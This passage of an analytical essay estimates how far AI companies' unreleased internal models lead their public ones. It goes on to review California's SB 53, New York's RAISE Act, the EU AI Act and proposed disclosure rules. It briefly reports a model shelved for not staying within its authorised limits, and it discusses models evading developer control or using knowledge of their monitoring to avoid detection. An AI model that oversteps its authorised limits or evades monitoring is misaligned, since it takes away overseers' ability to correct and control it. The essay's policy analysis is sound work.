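It is still possible to put a rough upper limit on OpenAI's pretraining lead. Pachocki describes the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as one that OpenAI has not yet reached, so its best model was probably above 0.70. GPT-6.2 is presumably better than Sol, which is at about 0.82. The difference between GPT-6.2 and the best internal model should therefore be less than 0.12. That is one and a half times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the lead could be anything from trivial to very large.

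The recent steep improvement matters more for anyone estimating a gap from dates. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research. He does say AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks a sudden run of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He was arguing for limits on development, and that prospect strengthens his case. But publishing the figures also let OpenAI's competitors see how far it had come, which is a real drawback for the company.

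Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Claude, because Anthropic had not published such figures when thezvi called on it to do so. He suggests that restrictions on what a company may say after selling shares to the public could prevent Anthropic from publishing them until 14 December.

### Whether a lead in mathematics extends to other work

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved less on office work than the threefold advantage on open mathematical problems might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, which uses projects from fields such as consulting and finance. It improved somewhat more in science, gaining 9 points on a test of scientific work at a computer.

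The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.2 Astra may not be based on the Navier–Stokes model. If it is, that model had a dramatic lead in mathematics but only a moderate one elsewhere. Otherwise, OpenAI may still have an unreleased model with a larger general lead. GPT-6.2 Astra also costs less than a third as much to use as GPT-6 Astra on both Agents' Last Exam and the science test, so some of OpenAI's progress may have gone into lowering the cost.

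A lead in mathematics could be unusually large because a computer can check a proof in Lean. This lets a developer reward correct answers in reinforcement learning without paying experts to mark them. It also makes it worthwhile to run thousands of agents, because a single success is enough and the company can discard every failure. A legal memo or an investment plan has no such test, so if 10,000 agents each write one, somebody still has to decide which is best.

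An announcement about one field doesn't show whether an unreleased model leads only in that field or more broadly. OpenAI's olympiad model had a huge advantage in contest mathematics, yet OpenAI chose to build its flagship product on GPT-5. Mythos Preview led on long programming tasks and in hacking, and was strong enough in other areas that thezvi still ranked it above a rival's new flagship four months later.

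### Models that developers shelved

Developers also hold back models that are unsafe, late or disappointing. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly. The model was probably somewhat more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so its release would have narrowed the gap. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra version customers had been able to use. If GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities fell between those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, it led the public version by at most a few points on the professional tests.

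Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). Meanwhile, it kept updating its smaller Flash models, reaching version 3.8 in early September, and announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. Google may have dropped 3.5 Pro because Gemini 4 was nearly ready and much better than 3.5 Pro. Without scores for 3.5 Pro, this explanation is only plausible, but it fits better than the idea that Google was hiding its best work while promoting Gemini 4.

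#### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a clearer example of an unreleased model that was less impressive than it seemed. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, and released two smaller Llama 4 models at the same time. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active at a time, and Meta said it already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. Meta had used it to help train Maverick, one of the smaller models.

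In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Meta never released Behemoth, and a year later it replaced the Llama 4 line with Muse Spark, the first model from a new team.

Meta's own staff found Behemoth disappointing, even though it had the features that usually persuade people that a company has a powerful secret model. It was enormous, Meta had published strong early scores for it, and the company was using it to help train its public models.

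### What elapsed time would have predicted

For most of these cases, nobody outside the company knows when the latest public model finished training. Adding a typical wait of one to three months to the time since its release gives a rough elapsed time, and 14 ECI points a year then gives the ceiling on the lead:

| Private model and date | Latest comparable public model | Estimated elapsed time | Largest expected lead | What was known or reported |
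|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 19 July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 4 to 6 months | 5 to 7 points | 35 marks out of 42, against about 7 |
| Meta's best private model, early April 2026 | Llama 4, April 2025 | 13 to 15 months | 15 to 18 points | Behemoth abandoned, Muse Spark about to come out |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 points | Broad lead, large in hacking |
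| Model 2, 18 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 to 5 months | 4 to 6 points | Moderate lead on CoBench |
| Navier–Stokes model, 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 4 points | Three times Astra's score on open problems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 points | Probably a modest lead |
| Claude used for the Riemann proof, 20 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 points | Very probably a correct proof, lead unknown |

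Someone forecasting from training dates could have predicted Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra reasonably well, as both seem to have been ordinary next versions, but would have had little warning of the mathematical results. The Navier–Stokes model had one of the shortest estimated times but one of the largest reported advantages.

Meta had by far the longest gap between releases. For much of the year before April 2026, its best-known unreleased model was one it had abandoned, although Muse Spark was nearly ready by that April. An estimate based only on dates would have given Meta the largest private lead in the table.

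A model could triple its score on open mathematics problems while gaining only a few ECI points overall, so a small expected lead in ECI is compatible with a large lead in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes model may have stayed under the general ceiling of 4 points, since OpenAI has published no comparable overall score for it. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with its ceiling, because it was ahead in several kinds of work and in June thezvi still thought it was ahead of Sol.

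The method fails differently for the model in the Hugging Face incident and for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Elapsed time gives a maximum lead for each, but neither has a published score, so nobody outside the companies can check whether either was ahead.

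## What developers must report about models used internally

California, New York and the European Union have all passed rules that bear on models a developer uses internally. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public when its staff began using a private model or how much better that model is than the ones on sale, so outsiders have to estimate the private model's lead.

### California's SB 53

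California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 probably exceeds that threshold, even on the low estimate of its training computation. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

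A company comes under the law as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. But it must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly testing. The report must include the model's release date, but it need not include the date training ended or the date staff first used the model.

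A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The framework describes procedures, so it need not mention any particular private model.

#### The three-monthly summaries

SB 53 addresses internal use most directly by requiring large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform Cal OES in writing.

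The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
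- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A summary may tell officials something about a private model's capabilities, because a developer can hardly assess the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack without testing how well the model hacks. But SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so a developer need not give test scores or compare the model with its public ones. The summary might also omit a lead in mathematics like that of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model.

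The public does not see the summaries. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety.

Even other officials may not see the internal-use summaries. The section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack allows Cal OES and the state's attorney general to send reports of safety incidents and warnings from employees to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries among the material they can share. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymised annual report, but only about incidents.

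Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a portal where developers can submit their summaries confidentially. In August 2026 the page contained none of the summaries. SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own, and some voluntarily publish similar material, such as the August 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic disclosed Model 2.

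Developers must report critical safety incidents separately, normally within 15 days, and state whether the incident involved internal use. A sudden improvement in a private model's abilities, however large, is not an incident under the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a major amendment in March 2026. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original text with a new article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amended act's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

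Every three months, large developers will have to send a summary of their internal-use risk assessments to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. These summaries will also be confidential.

The laws differ in ways that matter for private models. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register and renew every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. The Act also sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. But it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California may fall outside it.

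### Whether the EU AI Act reaches internal use

The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to a model that only its developer uses. It covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and companies that place AI systems on that market or put them into service there. An AI system is a model together with the software and tools needed to use it.

Pistillo argues that the Act could cover most internal deployment:

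1. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff a private programming assistant could therefore be putting a system into service.
2. The Act applies to a model only once it is on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
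3. A model needs tools and access to data to be much use inside a company, so developers normally build it into a system first.

The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, because they list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act excludes a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model used only for research meets those conditions, though the argument would be weaker if the model wrote training data for a product. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

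Kwon and Casper think the scientific exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up commercial model development, because that is work on a product. Their argument is persuasive as applied to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but regulators and courts have not tested it yet.

Location is another difficulty, since the leading American developers could keep a private model on American computers and let only American staff use it. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the results of the model's research. That would be a broad reading, and it is unclear how officials will interpret "in the Union".

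#### The Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each covered model that could pose large-scale risks. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A report on a public model could therefore alert officials to a private model that is helping to train the public model's successor.

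The company must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, but the company largely decides what counts as material.

According to Kwon and Casper, developers must submit a Model Report only for models on the market, so for purely internal models regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which most internally deployed models count as being on the market. If that reading is correct, developers must submit Model Reports for those models too.

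| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a model used only internally? | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Disputed |
| Main report on such a model | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Model Report, if the model counts as being on the market |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
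| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months from 2027 | At market placement and after material changes |
| Does the public see the report? | No | No | No |

### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules: unclear scope, fixed reporting dates for models that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on what developers tell them.

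Their main example of unclear scope in the two state laws is the word "extensively". A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines the word. This matters less for the quarterly summaries, because SB 53 requires them for any internal use.

The reporting dates are a bigger problem for anyone trying to track unreleased capabilities. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report.

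Three months is also the whole wait before release for many recent models, so a developer could finish a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model found its proof after eight days of training. If a developer sent a summary the day before such a run began, the next summary would not be due for nearly three months.

The third gap is the hardest to close. Both states require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither has an independent way to check the summaries. New York's register will list developers but not their private models. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know there was something to ask for.

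### What developers could disclose

Because these rules leave so much open, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of specific disclosures in April 2026. Developers would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their internal use changed significantly. They would publish a general version of each report and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR.

Most of the list concerns safety and oversight, but several items would help outsiders to judge a private lead:

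| Information | What it would help to show | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first internal use | Release lag | Not included |
| Scores on selected public benchmarks | Capability of the private model | Included |
| Broad comparison with public models | Capability gap | Included, among four priorities |
| Whether the private model is a variant of a public one | Whether the developer has a separate, stronger model | Included |
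| Share of internal AI use that runs on private models | How much the developer relies on them | Included |

Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how long each model had been in internal use, but gave this lower priority than what tasks the model does, how autonomously it works and how staff monitor it. That order makes sense for judging safety, but the date of first internal use would be the most useful single fact for measuring release lag. A developer would reveal little by publishing that date once the model was on sale. Claude Mythos Preview is such a well-documented case partly because the date its internal use began is known.

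The comparison with public models would be the most directly relevant to the capability gap. Charnock and colleagues think some developers' own policies may already require it. Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will cover internal models that may pose greater risks than its public ones, and OpenAI's safety framework applies to internal agents that are a substantial advance. But a broad comparison could be as vague as OpenAI's description of its Navier–Stokes model as "significantly more capable" than Astra.

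Benchmark scores would be more precise. The proposal suggests RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. The best models may be approaching the maximum on both, and two models that score near the maximum will look similar even if one is much better. A useful comparison would need harder tests, with the same tools and amount of computation for both models.

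### Objections from secrecy and security

AI companies have commercial reasons to resist these disclosures. Competitors could use information about a company's private model to learn about a new pretraining run long before the product appears, or to see how the company divides its chips between research and customers. They might also speed up their own work if they learned that the company was using much more AI in its research.

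Charnock and colleagues reply that developers could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay, or publish only rounded or relative figures. They note that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview before releasing it, and reported that the model had made its staff four times as productive on average. A delay would barely affect anyone checking an old claim about an unreleased model, but the public would still have to guess about the current one.

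The security objection is strongest for details of a company's safeguards. A description of how staff monitor a private model could help an attacker or the model itself avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues would share these details only with trusted reviewers and publish a general account. Outside review can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

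Thieves could use a published date or test score to work out which company has the model most worth stealing, even though neither would reveal how to defeat a safeguard. There is therefore a case for delaying publication when a company has a large lead and weak security.

Kwon and Casper accept that confidential oversight would need secure facilities and expert staff, but point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle sensitive information. American nuclear regulators, for example, keep inspectors at the plants.

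Companies may also look less carefully for problems if they must publish whatever they find, because the findings could embarrass them. Confidential reviews reduce that incentive but leave the public with less information.

### Checking the reports

A developer could understate what its private models can do. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a false report leaves a written record that officials can use later. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.5% of what OpenAI may have spent on pretraining GPT-4.5. Kwon and Casper suggest scaling fines to revenue, but even a large fine won't deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

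Outside testing is a better check. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of this kind to cover several companies. According to Pistillo, METR reported that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public one.

METR's figure is the most direct published estimate of the usual lead, and it fits the wait of one to three months suggested by release dates and knowledge cutoffs. But an average may not reveal an exception like Mythos Preview. METR's report also covers only February and March 2026, before OpenAI trained its Navier–Stokes model. The companies gave METR this access voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require them to give it again.
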